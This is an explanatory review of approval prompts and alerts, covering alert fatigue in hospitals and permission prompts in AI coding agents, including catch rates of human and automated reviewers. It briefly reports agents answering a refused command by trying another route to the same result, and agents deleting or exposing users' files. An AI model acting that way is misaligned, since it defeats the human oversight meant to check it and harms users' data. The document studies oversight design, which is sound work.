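# Human-in-the-loop requests that cost attention without adding understanding

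## What an approval or alert costs and what it should add

A human-in-the-loop request occurs when an automated system stops or signals to get a person's attention or decision. Hospital software makes one when a doctor orders a drug that clashes with another. An AI agent, a language-model system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as files, email or a command line, makes one before doing something its settings don't already permit. The request is meant to supply something the system lacks, usually the person's knowledge of what they wanted or their judgement of a risk. Many requests take the person's time without supplying either, and researchers disagree about the cause and the remedy.

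*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to clear out the leftovers of an earlier build and compile a project again. A coding agent, which writes and runs software, proposes the command `make clean && make`. Make is a standard tool that looks up what "clean" means in the project's Makefile. In one project, "clean" deletes the `build/` folder, which the next compile recreates. In another, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its recorded history. Because the command is the same in both projects, even someone who knows Make well and reads the command carefully cannot tell from it which folders it will delete.

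*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists a similar reported incident, in which an agent wrongly expanded `$HOME`, the shorthand for a user's personal folder, and ran a delete command on the whole folder. The paper's proposed safeguard can require approval for the exact command, but it cannot identify which files the command will delete or whether the user agreed to each deletion. Reviewing the finished code may not help either, because *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code.

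### Kinds of request and their parts

The line in the example would reach the user as an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one specific action before it runs. An alert warns that something may be wrong, and the person may act on it or override it (dismiss it and go ahead). A question asks for information or a preference that the system lacks. A checkpoint is a planned pause in a longer task for the person to review progress. All four have a trigger, a display, a set of possible answers and a consequence.

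| Kind | What triggers it | What it shows | What answers it allows | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | An action outside the agent's standing permissions | Usually the action itself, such as a command | Allow once, allow always, refuse | The action runs, or the agent tries another way |
| Alert | A rule or model detects a sign of trouble | A warning, sometimes with a reason | Act on it or override it | Work continues, changed or unchanged |
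| Question | A gap or ambiguity in the instructions | Some options or an empty field | A choice or free text | The agent continues on the basis of the answer |
| Checkpoint | A planned point in a longer task | The work so far | Confirm, correct, stop | The agent continues or redoes some steps |

A request can fail at any of these parts. The trigger for `make clean` is sound, because the command can destroy things, but the display is inadequate. The answers can also be too limited, since a user who can only allow or refuse cannot ask what "clean" does in this folder. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115 about such decisions. Two of its recommendations concern the later parts of a request: tools should make clear whether an action is reversible, and should distinguish refusing a single action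 from refusing a whole approach. At present, an agent may respond to a refused command by trying a different one to achieve the same result.

### Attention cost

A person who answers a request spends time and effort reading it, deciding, and returning to the interrupted work. Reading `make clean && make` takes a second or two, but deciding properly whether to approve it means opening the Makefile, which might take a minute. The effort of returning to work is the hardest to see, and psychologists have done a lot of work to measure it.

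Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) studied interruptions of only a few seconds in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*. Their 300 undergraduates repeated a cycle of seven steps whose initials spelled UNRAVEL. Each step required a choice between two answers about what was on the screen, such as whether a character was red or yellow. The screen didn't show which step came next, so participants had to remember their place. About every six steps, a box replaced the task, and participants had to copy a few characters into it before continuing.

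With four characters to copy, the interruption lasted 4.4 seconds on average, and the next step was out of order 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for later steps. With two characters, it lasted 2.8 seconds, about as long as one ordinary step of the task, and the error rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. Only the first step after the interruption was affected. People did the wrong step more often, but they did whichever step they chose as accurately as before. Measuring only speed would have missed most of the harm, because people slowed down only slightly after the longer interruptions (3.04 seconds compared with 2.73) and not measurably after the shorter ones.

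This matters for approval prompts because many people answer them in a few seconds and assume they have lost only those seconds. But the laboratory task relied heavily on the kind of memory that interruptions disturb. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier studies usually found the opposite pattern, in which people resumed more slowly but made no extra errors, perhaps because richer displays let them take time to rebuild their context. A programmer's editor is a rich display, so interruptions there may be more likely to cause delay than errors.

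When an interruption comes matters as well as how long it lasts. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people eighteen short tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding numbers or answering questions on a passage. Twelve times during the session, a second task covered the screen, and participants had to choose a headline for a news item or decide whether to buy or sell a stock. Everyone did the same work, but half the participants got the second task midway through a short task and the other half got it between two short tasks.

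Participants in the first group took 3% to 27% longer on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones, depending on the kind of task. In the second group, the extra tasks caused no detectable slowdown. Annoyance averaged 11.4 on a 25-point scale when the extra task interrupted the work and 7.3 when it came during a gap. On a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, anxiety rose over the session by 11.7 points in the first group and 6.3 in the second.

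The interrupted group made about twice as many mistakes, 0.22 per task against 0.11, but its mistakes were just as common on tasks that ran without interruption as on those that were interrupted. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people were holding back some attention in case another interruption arrived. If that is right, part of the harm comes from working with a system that may interrupt at any moment, and cutting one request from the day would not remove it.

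There is also weak evidence that people hurry through interruptions. They finished the second task about 15% faster when it interrupted their work, though the difference was not statistically significant. Bailey and Konstan explain that people wanted to get back to what they had been doing. Nothing depended on the headline in their experiment, but someone who hurries through an approval prompt is hurrying a safety decision.

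Interruptions do not always do harm. *The Effect of Interruption on the Decision-Making Process* reports no overall harm to people's final decisions, which is consistent with their remembering part of what they had read beforehand and using it. The size of the effect therefore depends on the work. For light work, Bailey and Konstan's timings give a rough estimate of the time taken. In the interrupted group, the second task itself took about 24 seconds for a headline and 16 for a stock decision, and getting back to the first task added another 3 to 4. Most of the time therefore went to reading and deciding. Someone halfway through tracing a fault in a large program has more to reconstruct than someone working on a column of figures, and probably needs longer than 4 seconds to do it, but this experiment did not test that.

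### When asking is worth it

Decision theory offers a way to weigh the attention a request takes against its benefit. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people make appointments from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using a classifier that Horvitz had first trained on about 1,000 messages. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar with a draft appointment without asking.

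Take first the choice between acting and doing nothing. Give every outcome a value V between 0 and 1, and let g be the probability, judging by the message, that the user wants the service. The expected utility (EU) of acting is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = g × V(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × V(act, unwanted)

The expected value of doing nothing has the same form, with V(nothing, wanted) and V(nothing, unwanted) as the two values. A higher probability g that the action is wanted makes acting better relative to doing nothing. The two are equal at the threshold g* = K / (K + B), where K is the harm that an unwanted action does compared with doing nothing, and B is the good that a wanted one does. If K is nine times B, the program should act only when it is more than 90% sure that the action is wanted.

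Asking the user adds a third line to the graph. Asking is usually worse than acting when the user wants the service, because the question is a nuisance, and better than acting when the user doesn't. This makes asking the best choice when the probability that the user wants the service falls in a middle range.

| | User wants the service | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
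| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With these values, the program should do nothing below a probability of about 29%, ask between 29% and 88%, and act above 88%. If the user is busy, a question is more disruptive. Lowering both values for asking by 0.1 to reflect this narrows the range for asking to between 43% and 75%. In Horvitz's theory, the more a user is focused on another task, the worse an unwanted action is and the higher the probability must be before the program acts. Horvitz also found that people took longer to be ready for help with long messages, so he had LookOut wait longer on those.

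The rule covers one decision at a time, and Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Should Users Check?* that long tasks need a schedule of checkpoints instead. LookOut also differs from the coding agent in that it asked users what they wanted, and users are rarely wrong about that. An approval prompt for `make clean` in effect requires the user to judge whether a command is safe, and the user may know no better than the agent. Horvitz's scheme has no separate term for a mistaken answer, so the designer would have to account for it in the values for asking.

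A simplified version brings that term into the open. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it runs, q the chance that the person would catch it, and c the attention cost of asking. If the agent runs the action without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the expected loss is p × (1 − q) × L, plus c. Asking is the better choice only when

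p × q × L > c

Suppose 1% of actions are wrong, a wrong one takes 120 minutes to repair, and each request takes 1 minute to answer. A person who catches 90% of wrong actions saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 120 = 1.08 minutes of repair per request, a net gain of about five seconds. A person who catches 15% saves 0.18 minutes, a net loss of about 49 seconds. With these figures the break-even catch rate is 83%, which is demanding. At a catch rate of 15%, more than one action in eighteen would have to be wrong for the requests to save time overall.

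Human reviewers sometimes catch only a small share of problems. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

The loss L is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files. Where a report made clear whether the data could be recovered, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, and in 23% the loss was total. Where it was clear when the user found out, 83% had noticed at once, 10% learned of it only later and 8% still did not know. These are all reports of harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents cause it, and people probably report bad losses more readily than trivial ones. They do suggest that two hours is far too low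 a figure for some mistakes. If L is a week of work, even a poor reviewer is worth asking. L can't sensibly be measured in minutes when an agent deletes personal photographs that have no backup or leaks a password.

The inequality also leaves out wrong refusals. A person who blocks a harmless action forces the agent to find another route or stop. Suppose this happens to 2% of harmless actions and wastes 5 minutes each time. That adds 0.99 × 0.02 × 5, or about 0.1 minutes per request, which is more than the careful reviewer's net saving of 0.08 minutes. So review can take more time than it saves even when the reviewer catches nine wrong actions in ten.

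Much of the argument over remedies is about which of these quantities to change. Some people think systems ask too often. They want people to incur c less often, and expect q to recover once requests are rare. Others want to raise q by showing more, such as a list of the files that a command would delete. A third group would have software approve the routine actions, so that those that reach a person have a higher p. Some researchers would make each decision more effortful, accepting a larger c in exchange for a larger q. None of these remedies can change only one quantity. A fuller display, for instance, takes longer to read, which raises c.

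### How researchers measure requests

Four measures recur in this literature.

- The approval rate is the share of approval prompts that a person allows.
- The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer, human or automated, stops. It corresponds to q.
- A comprehension score is the share of questions about a request that a person answers correctly, for example which files the action would change or whether they could undo it.
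- NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, is a questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.

NASA-TLX measures some of the demand on attention that timing alone misses. It cannot distinguish the effort of understanding the action from the effort of struggling with the interface, so it is most useful alongside a comprehension score.

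The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect, because the software logs every click, but also the easiest to misread. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, or nearly everything the agent proposed may have been fine, and the log would look the same in both cases. Salerno and colleagues warn tool designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

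The approval rate is a poor measure of how well someone catches harmful actions. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the prompts, and someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. Two people with the same approval rate can also perform very differently. If both approve 93%, each refuses 70 prompts. One who refuses at random stops 7% of the harmful actions on average, while the other might stop 9 of the 10 and wrongly block 61 harmless ones.

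To tell such people apart, someone has to know which actions were harmful, and in everyday use nobody has labelled them. Experimenters solve this by planting harmful actions themselves. Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks for testing automated reviewers and gave each a safe twin with the same files, request and command, changing only the code behind the command to make it harmless. The design would also work for testing people. A reviewer who approves both twins, or refuses both, has not told the dangerous command from the safe one, whatever their approval rate.

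## The view that people are asked too often

Supporters of this view accept that most requests look reasonable one at a time, but think there are too many of them. Each request leaves less attention for the next, so a person who has approved fifty harmless actions gives the fifty-first very little thought. Even a trivial warning that takes only a second to dismiss does harm, because it makes the person less likely to read a serious one. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, which have had this problem for longer than the makers of AI agents have.

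### Prescribing alerts

A doctor who enters a drug order may see an alert about an interaction with another drug, a recorded allergy or an unusual dose. Doctors override most of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier studies found override rates of 49% to 96%. Rates for drug interaction alerts tend to be near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 such alerts in 2020.

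Override rates may also be rising. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, describe two studies that followed allergy alerts over several years. In one, overrides rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, and in the other from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Rates this high mean that most of the interruptions changed nothing, although an override is not necessarily a mistake, since the doctor often has information missing from the record.

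Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a count from a large academic health system, where alerts that halt a clinician's work appeared 53,106 times a month on the wards and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That averages just under five seconds per alert, which is enough time to close it but probably too little to check the warning against the patient's notes.

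### Cognitive overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after exposure to many of them. Researchers disagree about its cause, and Ancker and colleagues separate two explanations. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or concentration to sort, and uninformative alerts make the sorting harder. If this is the cause, a hospital should cut uninformative alerts and simplify the work around them. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert works best when it is new and loses its effect as people get used to it. In that case, the hospital should retire old alerts or change how they look.

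Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 family-practice clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records covered about 431,000 visits from January 2010 to June 2013. They included 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as an overdue vaccine or diabetes test. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and 1,000 drug alerts a year.

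The researchers compared how often each clinician accepted alerts with several features of the clinician's work. They estimated the amount of work from the number of patients and visits a year, and its complexity from the number of alerts per visit and the number of illnesses among the patients. There were more than a million alerts, too many to judge for usefulness by hand, so the researchers counted repeats, meaning alerts that came up again for the same clinician and patient within a year. Earlier work had found that repeats were less likely to be informative.

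With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, after adjustment for the other measures. Those who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7%. The amount of work made no detectable difference, and clinicians with many patients accepted reminders about as often as clinicians with few.

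Repeats had a separate effect. They made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. The results for drug alerts were similar but weaker, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further.

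To test desensitisation, the researchers looked for reminders that were introduced during the study and stayed in use for at least six months. Six had enough data, from 46 clinicians. If clinicians become desensitised to a reminder, acceptance should start high and then decline. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, followed that pattern, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly before declining, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

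The study therefore supports overload, but in a narrower sense than the name suggests. Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them in one visit and when more of them were repeats. A heavy caseload alone did not reduce acceptance. These findings are correlations, and clinicians who receive many reminders may differ from others in ways not captured in the records.

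The test of desensitisation was also weak. It covered only six reminders, and Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that their clinicians already saw so many alerts that there may have been little room for further decline. They cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence on volume is also mixed. An influential earlier review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

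A later study offers a reason why repeats do so badly. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, examined 2,361 alerts at Sanford Health, an American health system. The alerts warned that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers, which may raise the risk of side effects. When the patient had no earlier prescription for these drugs, clinicians accepted the alert 96.1% of the time. When the last prescription was more than 409 days old, they accepted it 70.8% of the time, and when it was more recent, 25.1%. (The researchers set the line at 409 days after seeing where the responses divided.)

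General fatigue is a poor explanation for that pattern, because a clinician who had stopped reading alerts would have ignored them for new patients too. Clinicians probably saw little reason to stop a drug that the patient had apparently taken without trouble. If so, a repeated alert fails because it adds nothing to what the clinician already knows, which is a good reason to remove it.

### Habituation to warnings

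Ancker and colleagues looked for a decline over months, but experiments on computer security warnings have found habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly, over much shorter periods. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second showing and fell further with later ones. It fell much less when the warnings' appearance changed between showings. A second experiment, which tracked mouse movements, also favoured the changing warnings.

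A familiar image takes less effort to see, so reduced activity in a visual area does not prove that anyone made a worse decision. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) also tested whether people heeded warnings. They scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined, though it partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings changed in appearance.

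These results can be reconciled with the New York study. Ancker and colleagues averaged acceptance over whole months, which would have hidden a steep drop between the first and second showing of a reminder. People may therefore habituate within a few exposures, after which their attention stays low but steady. The studies also measured different things. A clinician can take in a reminder at a glance, with little activity in the visual areas, and still order the vaccine.

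Habits can also carry over from one kind of request to another. *Trained to Accept? A Field Experiment on Consent Dialogs* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested different wording and buttons for a consent dialog on about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, while polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made consent less likely. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence screens had taught people to accept anything that looked like one. A lack of interest in privacy is unlikely to be the reason, since these people had chosen to install a privacy tool.

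This kind of habit limits what any one designer can achieve by asking less often. If a coding agent shows only one prompt a day, its user may still approve it by reflex, having learned to do so from cookie banners and installers. Changing how the prompt looks might help for a while, since that slowed habituation in the experiments, but it would not make the command easier to understand.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

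The fullest figures on coding agents come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains why the company was replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex.

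The comparison suggests that users can give the same tool real scrutiny. It doesn't show that frequency is the cause, because a plan also gives the reader more information than a command does and invites opinions about how to do the work. And as the earlier arithmetic showed, even a perfect reviewer approves nearly every request when nearly all of them are harmless.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts excessive, because many have taken steps to stop them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow-rule for Bash, the program through which the agent runs commands. An allow-rule is a standing permission for commands of a certain form. Some are narrow, but Anthropic counts 5% that allow any command and another 43% that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad, because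 a Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with a Bash rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Some 62% of users had at some point either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In those sessions, no approval prompt can catch anything. Perhaps the best argument for the view that people are asked too often is that frequent requests can drive them to switch the requests off, leaving no human review at all.

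*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of devices that track patients' pulse, breathing and similar signs, reports that some nursing teams disabled or avoided alarms because they were exhausted by earlier experience. Of the review's 48 studies of alerting, 30 found mainly negative effects.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how many dangerous commands people approve. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

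The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The view predicts this decline, and no other evidence on coding agents shows it as directly. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in an announcement promoting it. The testers also were not working on their own projects, and people whose own files were at risk might read more carefully.

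The link with session length is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. General tiredness would also produce a decline, regardless of the number of prompts. Even the early figure is only 17%, which is hard to attribute to earlier prompts in the session.

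If the prompts do cause the decline, a needless request takes time to answer and also lowers the catch rate for every request after it. Suppose a session contains one dangerous command whose damage would take 120 minutes to repair, and each prompt takes a minute to answer. If the command comes last of 60 prompts, a 5% chance of catching it saves an average of 6 minutes of repair, but answering the prompts takes an hour, for a net loss of 54 minutes. If it comes last of 10, a 17% chance saves an average of about 20 minutes and answering takes 10, for a net gain of about 10 minutes.

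People who click without reading spend far less than a minute on each prompt. At five seconds each, the 60 prompts take 5 minutes, and their benefit is just about worth that time. The shorter session is still better because the person is more than three times as likely to catch the dangerous command. But the example assumes that somebody can remove 50 harmless prompts without also removing the dangerous one.

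### Removing, ranking and grouping requests

Hospitals can often find good candidates for removal, because a few alerts account for many of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, over the first half of 2023, excluding alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

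The worst alert reminded staff to verify the medicines that a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. The hospital's experts attributed this to the order of work, because the alert appeared if a physician opened the medicines list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended changes to some alerts but gave no figures for what happened afterwards. About half of the interruptions had some connection with regulation or compliance, which makes them harder to delete.

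Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, report a before-and-after result from Gunma University Hospital in Japan. Of the hospital's 615 doctors and dentists, 154 answered their survey. Among the 150 who prescribed drugs, 76% found the alerts useful, but 81% thought there were too many and 55% said they sometimes dismissed them without examining the content. The hospital removed two unpopular alerts that together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One merely announced that a drug was powerful, and the other warned that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription of seven or more drugs.

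After the alert's removal, the rate of prescriptions for powerful drugs did not jump, and its trend turned slightly downward. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a small but statistically significant increase, so the alert may have been restraining some doctors. Takizawa and colleagues observed no harm to patients from the change, but their before-and-after measurements covered only prescribing. They did not test whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, as proponents of the view would also expect.

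Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study that comes closer to testing this. When a children's hospital removed irrelevant interaction alerts, the share of alerts that its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. But the share can fall without anyone becoming more attentive. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will still override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. To show that attention had recovered, a study would have to compare responses to the same serious alerts before and after the trivial ones were removed.

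Hospitals are slow to remove alerts even where staff agree that there are too many. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 15 clinicians who received alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and 7 people who helped run the system. The clinicians said that frequent false alarms had made them distrust the alerts, and that they ended up overriding most of them whether or not they were appropriate. The hospital had thousands of alerts and retired between zero and two a month, so removing a thousand would take more than forty years.

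The interviews also explain the delay. To retire an alert, the information systems team generally had to persuade the committee that had requested it. Safety managers worried more about a missing warning than an ignored one, and adding an alert took fewer resources than fixing the process behind the error. One member of the systems team considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. The 15 clinicians interviewed may not be typical, since only 4 were recruited from about 444 emailed and the other 11 were suggested by colleagues. This does not affect the account of how alerts accumulate, which comes from the people who manage the system.

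Hospitals can also rank alerts by seriousness, so that only the most serious interrupt forcefully. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) gives results from a specialist hospital that used three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings 54.2%, and reminders only 1.0%. The levels differ in both the seriousness of the problem and the force of the alert, so the gaps between them do not measure the effect of ranking. But much of the output was nearly useless, since reminders made up 42% of the alerts (52,146 of about 124,000) and intercepted only 517 prescriptions.

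There is less evidence for grouping. Some of the Boston clinicians wanted the system to hold non-urgent alerts and show them together at a quieter time, such as the afternoon, when they write their notes. This would fit Bailey and Konstan's finding that interruptions annoy people less between tasks than during one, but Khan and Schnipper did not test grouping. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) describes a system that showed certain alerts only when the doctor pressed a check button. Most of these alerts were correct in general, but many were irrelevant to the patient, so doctors who pressed the button still got too many.

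Intensive-care units have tried letting nurses reduce alarms themselves. Xie, Liu and He (2026) point out in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that monitor alarms differ from prescribing alerts because they are triggered by device measurements and require a different response. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), nurses received training and a bedside prompt to adjust alarm settings to each patient and remove unnecessary alarms. They responded to alarms faster than nurses in the comparison unit and had better scores on a fatigue questionnaire. The training and the alarm changes were introduced together, so either could explain the improvement. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (2026), a review of such efforts, found too little evidence to say which approach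 works best or whether the gains last.

Useless requests are harder to remove from coding agents than from hospital alert systems. A hospital alert has a fixed trigger and a record of thousands of earlier responses, so a committee can see when one is nearly always useless. But `make clean` can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, and an allow-rule for it would silence the prompt in both.

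## The view that requests do not show enough to judge them

People who hold this view think that many bad approvals happen because the prompt leaves out facts that even a careful person would need to decide. Someone who sees the prompt for `make clean && make` once a month, with a clear head and plenty of time, still can't tell from it which folders the command will delete. Asking less often would spare them some uninformed decisions but wouldn't improve the rest. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the action has had its effect.

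### What a reviewer needs to see

To judge an action, a reviewer needs five pieces of information. A raw command on one line supplies one of them.

| What the reviewer needs | What it is for | What `make clean && make` shows |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | Comparing the action with what the user allowed | Nothing |
| The exact action | Knowing what will run | The full command |
| Its effect | Knowing which files will change or what data will leave | Nothing, because the effect depends on the Makefile |
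| How it follows from earlier steps | Spotting that an earlier step changed what this one does | Nothing |
| Whether the user can undo it | Deciding how much care to take | Nothing |

People can fill some of these gaps themselves, since a user remembers roughly what they asked for and a programmer can open the Makefile. But people forget details over a long task, and someone who answers a prompt in five seconds has not checked the file.

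Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, add that the display should draw on a record of what the agent actually did, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The tool should also check the action again if its details change after the review.

Even a complete display provides only part of what oversight requires. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists four components: knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing enough of its actions, having real control over it, and intervening in time when it fails.

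### Commands that hide their effects

The effect is usually the hardest of the five to supply. In one example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex proposed a short, dense script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The prompt showed the whole script, although its only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" in one place. A prompt that named the file and the two words would have been shorter and much easier to judge. Short commands can be just as obscure. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

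User review was a factor in 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 of them (about 28% of all reports), the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 (about 11%), the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. A few reports fell into both groups.

On those numbers, missing information looks like the smaller problem, but it is hard to separate from the problem of excessive prompts. The researchers conclude that prompts that are both excessive and uninformative drive users to allow everything. The 80 would include anyone who switched the prompts off because they could never make sense of them.

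The researchers propose showing people the effects of commands instead of asking them to predict those effects. Their experimental filesystem, YoloFS, lets the agent run its commands but keeps the changes separate from the real files. At the end, the user sees which files the agent modified, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. In the `make clean` example, the user would see the deletion of `src/` before it became final.

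This works only for changes that a computer can hold back. If a command reads a password and sends it to a stranger, a later review cannot undo that, so YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, and they needed fewer interactions with the user when they used it. Those figures do not measure how well people judge the final list of files. The list could be long, and people can skim it as easily as they can skim a command.

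### What agents display now

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen of them pause to ask for approval while they work, and what they display when they ask ranges from almost nothing to an expandable summary.

| What the user sees | Where Wang and colleagues found it |
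|---|---|
| "Allow this action?" with no context | ChatGPT Actions; the default in Manus, a general-purpose agent |
| The raw command or call | The default in Claude Code |
| The command and why it is risky | Gemini CLI, when the agent asks for wider permissions; checkpoints in Microsoft Agent Framework |
| The file changes, line by line | File edits in Claude Code; code reviews in Devin, a coding agent |
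| An outline of the plan | Devin |
| A summary that opens to show detail | Cursor's administrator settings; GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

Wang and colleagues observe that users see a full preview when they review a file edit or a plan, which are the rarest requests, but only a single line of text for each command, the most common request. This is partly because the tool already has the old and new text when an agent edits a file and can print both, whereas a command's effect may be unknown until it has run.

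The survey relied on public documentation and counted features, so it did not measure how many prompts of each kind people see. It also describes the products as they were in April. Since then, Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with an automated check.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which seems to support fuller displays. But Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so users may find more to object to in a plan. A fair test would put the same harmful step in a plan and in a command prompt, and compare how often people caught it.

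### Android permissions

Phones offer a longer record of what happens when people must approve something they don't understand. In 2011, the last screen before installing an Android app listed the permissions it requested. Each permission had a general category in large type and a specific label in small type. Tapping it opened a fuller explanation, sometimes with an example of how a malicious app could abuse the permission. The user could accept all the permissions or cancel the installation.

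In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and interviewed another 25, whom they watched installing apps. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The share was nearly the same in the observations, where 4 of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess looked at the permissions while installing a coupon app. Another 10 knew about the permissions list but didn't look, and the remaining 10 had never noticed it.

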